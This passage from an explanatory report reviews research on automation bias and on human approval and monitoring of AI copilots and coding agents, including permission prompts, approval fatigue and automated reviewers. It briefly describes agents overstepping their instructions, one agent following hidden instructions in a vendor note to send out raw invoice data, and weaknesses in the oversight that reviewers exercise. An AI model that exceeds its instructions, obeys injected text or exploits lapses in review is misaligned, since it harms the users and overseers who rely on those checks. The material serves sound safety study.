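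Neither the early figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Requiring a corrected value made people reject fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. The extra typing seems to have made people less willing to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. The requirement would still do more harm than good in an office where missing an error is much worse than questioning a correct figure.

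The kind of error mattered much more than any of these conditions. Participants caught 82% of figures with a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure. In another table, the AI's figure was correct, but 79% of participants rejected it. To recognise that it was correct, they had to know two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. Participants did worse than guessing in both cases, more likely because they did not understand the rules than because they deferred to the AI.

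The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't establish how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused. It provides better evidence about who misses errors. People with a more favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about these attitudes a week earlier. They could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between enthusiasts and sceptics may explain the result.

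### Professionals make the same errors

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that estimates of automation bias may be inflated because online participants have little reason to care whether, for example, an emissions figure is right. Of the studies it reviewed, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine had used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and given them work in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies in which experts did tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none.

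Experts can still be badly misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The AI was simulated, as in the emissions experiment. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

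Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked teachers in Greece to review student work with a deliberately wrong score. The study included 1,339 teachers, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals. To separate deference to AI from deference to any advice, the researchers attributed the same wrong score to either an AI or a human. In one version, the work deserved an eight but had received a five, and the teacher could see from the ticks on the page that the total was wrong.

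The researchers then measured how far each score still was from a fair one after the teacher had revised it. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, this gap was 22% larger for harsh scores labelled as AI-generated than for harsh scores labelled as a colleague's. If teachers left an average error of 1 point in a colleague's score, for example, they would leave 1.22 points in the AI's. For scores that were too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference. These results suggest that teachers defer to AI only in some circumstances, although one of the study's conclusions reported in the press was that they defer to it without questioning it enough.

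In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but not those of specialists. When the model's output was biased, much of the gain disappeared. The people who benefit most from a copilot may therefore also be the least able to tell when it is wrong, which would fit the pattern among the radiologists.

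### Explanations and stated uncertainty

The evidence that users can better see where a copilot's reasoning fails when it explains its advice is weak. The studies of reliance described earlier gave no clear sign that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when the output is harder to verify.

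An explanation helps when it makes checking the advice easier than doing the work again, but many explanations only make the advice more persuasive. If the copilot writes that a supplier is well known and the amount is typical, the clerk has more to read but no easier way to find the fraud. She can check in two seconds if it instead shows the account number on the invoice beside the one in the supplier's file.

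Another approach is to make people think before they accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, so these designs may help less with employees who tend to accept advice without thinking it through.

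*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three further remedies on 400 people. Everyone answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and answered again. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong.

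One group received plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with the words the model was least certain about highlighted. The fourth received advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which the participant and the AI had disagreed.

| Form of advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed correct advice |
|---|---|---|
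| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| With the answer left unstated | 37% | 58% |

All three remedies led people to accept wrong advice less often, though the evidence for the reminder was borderline (p = 0.05). Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated also seem to have led people to accept correct advice less often, but those declines could be due to chance. Only the reminder improved the balance between accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

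The reminder's success on the logic questions could easily be luck. The reminder did not clearly improve the balance in the bean task. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this balance across both tasks, using several definitions of reliance for the beans, and only the reminder's result on the logic questions reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). They also warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent reminder. Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" repeatedly and did no better for it.

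The drawbacks of the other remedies are clearer in the bean task. Some participants saw the steps of the AI's calculation but had to work out the final number themselves. The share who moved their answers at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Highlighting reduced the share who adopted good advice almost in full from 47% to 30%. People seem to have become warier of all advice without getting better at recognising bad advice.

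When a copilot is usually right, general wariness leads people to reject many correct suggestions to avoid a few wrong ones. Suppose a clerk disagrees with her copilot 100 times, and the copilot is right in 90 of those cases. At the experiment's rates for logic questions, she would follow about 59 of the 90 correct suggestions and six of the ten wrong ones without highlighting. With highlighting, she would follow about 47 correct suggestions and four wrong ones. She would lose 12 or 13 correct answers to avoid two wrong ones. Her actual rates would probably differ, since participants in the experiment received bad advice about half the time. But this tradeoff is worthwhile only where following a wrong suggestion does far more damage than missing a correct one, as it might with a changed bank account.

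Professionals already neglect good advice in some settings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own. Making those physicians more wary of the model's advice could have left them worse off.

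Over-reliance can remain even when people answer a question before seeing an AI's advice. Every participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, so the experiment can't measure how much this helps. But with plain advice, people who had already committed to a different answer still followed the AI in 56% of the cases where it was wrong. On the logic questions, their confidence also rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one. A firm therefore can't count on its employees to ask for a second opinion when they need one.

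### Remedies that need a person to decide

Several of these remedies change what happens before a person chooses, so they stop working once an agent acts without waiting for that choice. This is clearest with deciding first, because a clerk can still work out what she would have paid after the agent pays an invoice, but she can't prevent the payment. Delaying advice or showing it only on request serves no purpose when the agent gives none. The agent also can't leave its answer unstated, because the bank needs an exact sum and account number.

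If the agent waits for approval, the clerk could still make her own decision before seeing what it proposes. She might look up the supplier's account number herself before opening the proposed payment. This gives her back some of the work, so the company would probably require it only for a few risky payments.

An agent's log can still include explanations, highlighting and reminders, which can help a supervisor choose which payments to examine, but only if she opens the log. Supervisors can also still be trained, but the training in Skitka's study reduced only commission errors. When an agent acts alone, its supervisor is mostly at risk of omission errors, because the agent gives her no suggestion to weigh.

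Objecting also takes more work after the agent has acted. A clerk can simply ignore a copilot's bad suggestion, but a clerk who doubts a completed payment has to call the bank and perhaps the supplier. In the emissions experiment, even having to type a single number made people object less often.

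## What happens when people approve an agent's actions one by one

A company can make objecting easy again by having the agent stop and ask before it acts. A person can then refuse with one keystroke, before any money has moved or any file has changed. Most of the evidence on this arrangement comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer.

### What a permission prompt shows and what approval allows

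Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the developer before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, it doesn't ask before read-only commands, such as listing the files in a folder. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one setting in which it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. In another, it works freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and asks before going outside it.

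When Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. "Yes" allows that one command. "No" stops the agent unless the developer adds a comment, which the agent uses as guidance for continuing. The developer can also answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which creates an allow-rule. This rule is permanent within the project if it covers a command, but permission for file edits ends with the session.

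An allow-rule matches the text of a command, whatever the command does. If a developer allows every command that starts with `python`, the agent can run any Python program, including one it has just written.

The person answering a prompt often can't see what the action will do either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. Someone who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises everything in that script.

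People can miss what a command will do even when the screen shows it. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

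### Why a high approval rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic takes these figures as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many permission requests.

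As with Anna and Ben, the approval rate alone can't establish that. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. In manual mode, 720 would have interrupted the user. A separate model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person approved 713 of the 720, or 99%. If its decisions were about right, a developer who approved 97% of such prompts would be refusing more than necessary. But this automated reviewer makes mistakes, and Claude Code requests approval for different actions, so 99% is only a rough guide to what a careful person would approve.

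The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because refusing a plan means something different. According to Anthropic's documentation, the only way for a developer to refuse a plan is to answer "No, keep planning" and then tell the agent what to change. Someone who likes most of a plan may well choose that answer. Some of the 39% are therefore ordinary requests for revision, which a one-line command seldom needs. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their permission decisions. They recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may have just been tired.

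The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for commands by hand. It says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow whole programming languages, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule lets the agent do nearly anything; if they are shares of the rule-writers, about a quarter of all users do. Anthropic also reports that 62% had at some point either switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI who allow every command beginning with `python`.

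These habits also distort the approval rate. Developers who have already allowed almost everything exercise the least control, but they hardly affect the 97% figure because they answer few prompts.

Developers also admit to approving actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, a sample not chosen to be representative. Of these, 64% said they often did this for at least one of seven types of action. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

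Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance. This matters because reading the code afterwards won't show that the agent deleted a database or copied a password while writing it.

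Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents weren't more careful either. Of this group, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make anyone careless, so some other difference between the groups probably explains the gap. Still, the result gives companies little reason to expect that circulating such stories will lead to closer review. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code, however, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review.

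### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

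The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six it allowed. The other numbers in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
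|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the automated reviewer, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The automated reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person to every decision would have raised the catch rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

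The testers added even less to the automated reviewer than their low catch rate would suggest, because they mostly caught commands that it also blocked. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed, or six of 116. If their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The share of dangerous commands they caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with the length of the session.

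This looks like approval fatigue, though part of the fall may have another cause. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. 17% is already very low, so tiredness late in the session can't account for most of the misses.

The setting probably explains some of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose agent could damage a real customer database. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly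 asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The results also don't include how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused about 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, then catching 5% of dangerous commands late in the session would mean they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused almost none, the few dangerous commands they caught would reflect real attention.

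The experiment is worth replicating because Anthropic built the automated reviewer, paid for the experiment and published the result in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting instructions that attackers hide in files and packages.

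Anthropic made more modest claims for its automated reviewer in an earlier article. The version in use at the time missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". That is consistent with the August experiment, which compared the software with people who were mostly not reviewing carefully. The August announcement still recommends that developers check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For everything else, manual approval is becoming the exception. According to the documentation, most interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start with the automated reviewer switched on.

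### When asking less often is safer

If attention runs out, each unnecessary prompt makes the next necessary one less likely to get a proper look. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this effect. A filter gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. Actions below a chosen threshold run without approval, and the rest go to a human reviewer who gets tired. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability:

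r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before tiredness sets in. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the probability of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, so it falls to 20% after 65 reviews.

A dangerous action can now get through if the filter scores it too low to send to the reviewer, or if the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold means the filter misses fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer misses more. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge, to find what share of actions to send to the reviewer so that the least danger got through.

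| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to ask about | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking a person about every action was less safe than asking selectively at each capacity. But the selective approach still asked about roughly two in three actions, because 83 of the 125 should have gone to a person. That share is far smaller in real work, so a company can't apply these percentages to its own agents.

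Turan also says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The curve assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, but Anthropic's testers missed more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even early on. The labels are another weakness, because one person decided which actions were dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, it labeled 45 safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 safe as a pragmatic one. A firm that wants to filter approval requests so that people see only risky actions has to decide first what it considers risky.

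The rates from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough check with less generous assumptions. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If a person catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the chance of catching this one is the average of the two rates, 11%.

If a filter sends her only 20 of the requests and lets the other 80 run, she never gets tired and catches 17% of the dangerous commands that reach her. But the filter may not send her the dangerous one. Her overall chance of catching it is 17% times the chance that the filter sends it to her, which is higher than the 11% she would catch without a filter only if the filter sends it more than about 65% of the time. A filter that picked 20 requests at random would send her the dangerous one 20% of the time, so she would catch it only 3.4% of the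 time.

Even a perfect filter would raise her catch rate to only 17%. At these rates, filtering spares her 80 interruptions but does not make her a reliable check.

She might do better than 17% if the filter made dangerous requests more common among those she saw. People catch more when they expect to find something. In the browser game, about 34% of the commands were threats, the players knew to look for them, and the average player caught about two thirds. But that vigilance also led players, 45% of the time, to refuse a harmless command that clears out old build files, and scalex.dev reports that only about one in five players caught every threat while refusing no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Even if the filter raised the share of dangerous requests from one in 100 to one in 20, they would still be far rarer than in the game.

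Asking people for approval less often also doesn't guarantee that they make better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first set four rules, which covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Each rule either let the agent go ahead, required it to ask, or forbade the action.

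The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the people who set them stopped only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw every prompt. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps having set rules made people feel protected, though the experiment can't confirm that. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setters later than the other participants. Some of the "excessive" actions may have been welcome, since nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

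This result undermines the idea that the number of prompts is the main problem, but it doesn't refute Turan's model, because eighteen actions are too few to wear anyone out. For a third group, a model approved the routine actions and left ten for people to review, including all seven excessive ones. This group stopped 54% of the excessive actions, also no better than the group that saw everything.

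### Approving plans or consequences

People could also approve a plan instead of individual actions. A plan covers a whole task in language a person can read, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with it. In Claude Code, the first option listed approves the plan and sends the actions that follow to the automated reviewer, so the plan may be the last thing the developer approves.

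People sometimes change an agent's plan, but they don't reliably do so when the plan is wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. About half could edit the agent's plan before the agent carried it out. When the plan was perfect, as it was for three of the tasks, between 75% and 97% of participants were right about whether to trust it, depending on the task and group. Only 3% to 27% were right for the three tasks with flawed plans. Most people seem to have trusted any plan that looked plausible.

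Being able to edit the plans did not improve these judgements overall. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the average quality of the worst plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale, but lowered that of the perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The agent used an older language model. Today's plans probably contain fewer errors, which may make the remaining ones harder to spot. Given these results, a high rate of rejected plans in the Claude Code figures doesn't mean that developers are catching the bad ones.

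A plan also can't cover what the agent only finds out along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) placed a few checkpoints inside the task, chosen to minimise the total time the person and the agent would spend checking, correcting and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their checkpoints with approving every step. A schedule that saves time when mistakes only mean redoing some work could also leave out the check before an irreversible payment.

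The most direct way to deal with an uninformative approval prompt is to show the reviewer what the action would lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable, so the reviewer cannot tell from the request that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

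Hossain and colleagues built a screen that shows the reviewer the original instruction verbatim, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. In this case, it shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The software takes these facts from a log of what the agent did and doesn't use the agent's own description. The reviewer can open the supporting records and has to decide whether the effect breaks the instruction.

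The study compared this screen with three others and had 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
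| The same, with the user's instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. Stating the consequence appears to have helped further, but the evidence for this is weak. After adjustment, the share of harmful requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, and the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on several steps in sequence, where people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

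The statements in this experiment were also always correct, but in an office, software would have to produce them. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately, it detected 89% of 120 violations. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the statements might well approve the violations the software missed, the same kind of omission error that Skitka's students made with their gauges.

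For the fraudulent €4,800 invoice, a useful statement would be that the payment goes to an account that is not in the supplier's file. At 33 seconds per decision, the clerk could review 300 invoices a week in less than three hours, so time alone would not rule out reviewing each one. But the experiment is a poor guide to how well she would do, because each participant made only 12 decisions and half of the requests were harmful, while she might approve thousands of genuine invoices before the first fraudulent one.

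## What happens when people monitor instead of approving

A company may decide that approving every payment isn't worth a clerk's time, let the agent pay by itself, and ask the clerk to watch instead. Fraud is as rare as before, but now no prompt directs her attention to any particular payment.

### Why watching is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same arrangement in process plants and cockpits. She argued that designers who see operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to the operators. Much of that remaining work is watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

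People are bad at that kind of watching. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. In the invoice example, the alert for unusual amounts was such an alarm, and it missed the fraud.

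If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Operators who try to check everything may do worse than they would without the computer. She mentions a study in which a computer aid lowered performance because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

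Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but AI agents often don't. If an agent can't find the purchase order for an invoice, for example, it might match the invoice to a similar order and carry on, and the clerk would see only a completed payment.

One of her points is more encouraging for offices. Taking over is hardest when the process can't be stopped, as with an aircraft in the air. She recommended stopping first where that is easy and does little harm, which is true of many office agents. If her company is one of those that can halt an agent at once, a clerk who suspects a problem can pause all payments and spend the afternoon finding out what happened. The clerk's main difficulty is then noticing that something is wrong.

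*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review, found that these problems remained even though computers had become faster and more reliable.

### Steady performance and falling attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how an automatic system's track record affects the person watching it. In two experiments, 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

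For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures. This fits the explanation that people check less when most checks find nothing wrong.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied. Participants could evidently see the failures but missed them when steering and fuel management competed for their attention. This qualifies Bainbridge's pessimism, though half-hour sessions can't show how well someone would monitor for a whole working day.

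This result is a problem for a company that bought an invoice agent to free its clerk for other work, because people with other work are the ones who miss failures. The company could pay someone to only watch payments, but that would use up much of what the agent saves.

Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate, so it would also be unwise for the company to make the agent less reliable from time to time to keep the clerk alert. The company might instead plant a few fake invoices and tell her afterwards which ones they were. This would give her something to find without making the agent worse, although neither Bainbridge nor Parasuraman and colleagues tested it.

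### Taking over after a failure

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to understand it. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel, so if she has to act quickly, she does so with very little information. Her skills may also have faded from lack of use.

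Psychologists call this picture situation awareness, a person's grasp of what a system is doing now and what it is likely to do next. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied how automation affects it by giving people a navigation task with help from an expert system, an older kind of AI program that applies rules written by specialists. After the expert system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working through the information themselves to passively receiving it.

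If that explanation is right, a better screen can solve only part of the problem. A clerk who monitors payments may have access to the same invoices as a clerk who makes payments, but she hasn't had to use those invoices to decide anything.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a wider trade-off, in which a higher degree of automation ("DOA") improves results when the automation works but worsens them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

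The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated that ranking with how well people did. A correlation of +1 means results always improved with more automation, −1 means they always got worse, and 0 means there was no relation.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
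| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. An AI system doesn't have to act alone to be in the riskier group. A copilot is already helping to choose an action when it recommends paying an invoice instead of only listing the differences between the invoice and the order.

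The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments contributed a score for performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's four authors had worked on both. The correlations also don't measure how much worse people did, because the ranks recorded only which differences were statistically significant. The experiments also differed from office work in how visible failures were. After a complete breakdown, people had to do the task by hand again, so they could hardly overlook the failure, whereas an agent that pays the wrong account goes on working normally.

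### Does the effect hold for professionals?

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea on expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody should expect to predict performance in one from experiments on the other.

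The crews used a computerised system that helped them carry out the plant's procedures, in a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. When a valve in the plant failed to close, crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and one measure of their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

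Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most convincing is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice, but here the valve broke and the procedure system kept working. A working aid would naturally help people deal with a broken valve.

The awareness measure has a similar weakness. Operators had to say which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real difference in how crews handled the fault. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the claim that automation helps when it is working properly.

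The last objection is weaker. Wickens and colleagues think the operators' own ratings deserved more weight, because these suggested that operators felt further out of the loop with more automation. But the studies of trust found that people's accounts of how they rely on a machine are an unreliable guide to what they do.

Wickens and colleagues were defending their own model, but they accepted that nobody has established whether the effect holds in complex workplaces. The nuclear study still gives reason to think that automation that is working properly can help people handle problems elsewhere. If the bank's payment system went down, for example, a well-functioning invoice agent might help the clerk work out which suppliers were still waiting for payment.

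The laboratory experiments are the better guide to what happens when the agent itself goes wrong. A clerk who watches payments alone between other jobs also probably resembles a student with a joystick more than a trained crew watching one plant together. The direction of the effect is therefore plausible for offices, but its size is unknown.

### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervised Claude Code during real work in late 2025 and early 2026, before the automated reviewer became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

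Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic measured interruptions per turn, the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

According to Anthropic, these trends show people changing how they supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting, perhaps with a better sense of when that is. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without interruption.

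Experienced users may be skilled monitors, or they may have stopped paying close attention and interrupt only when something obvious happens. Interruptions might rise in either case, because users who have switched off approval can no longer refuse an action at the prompt and have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

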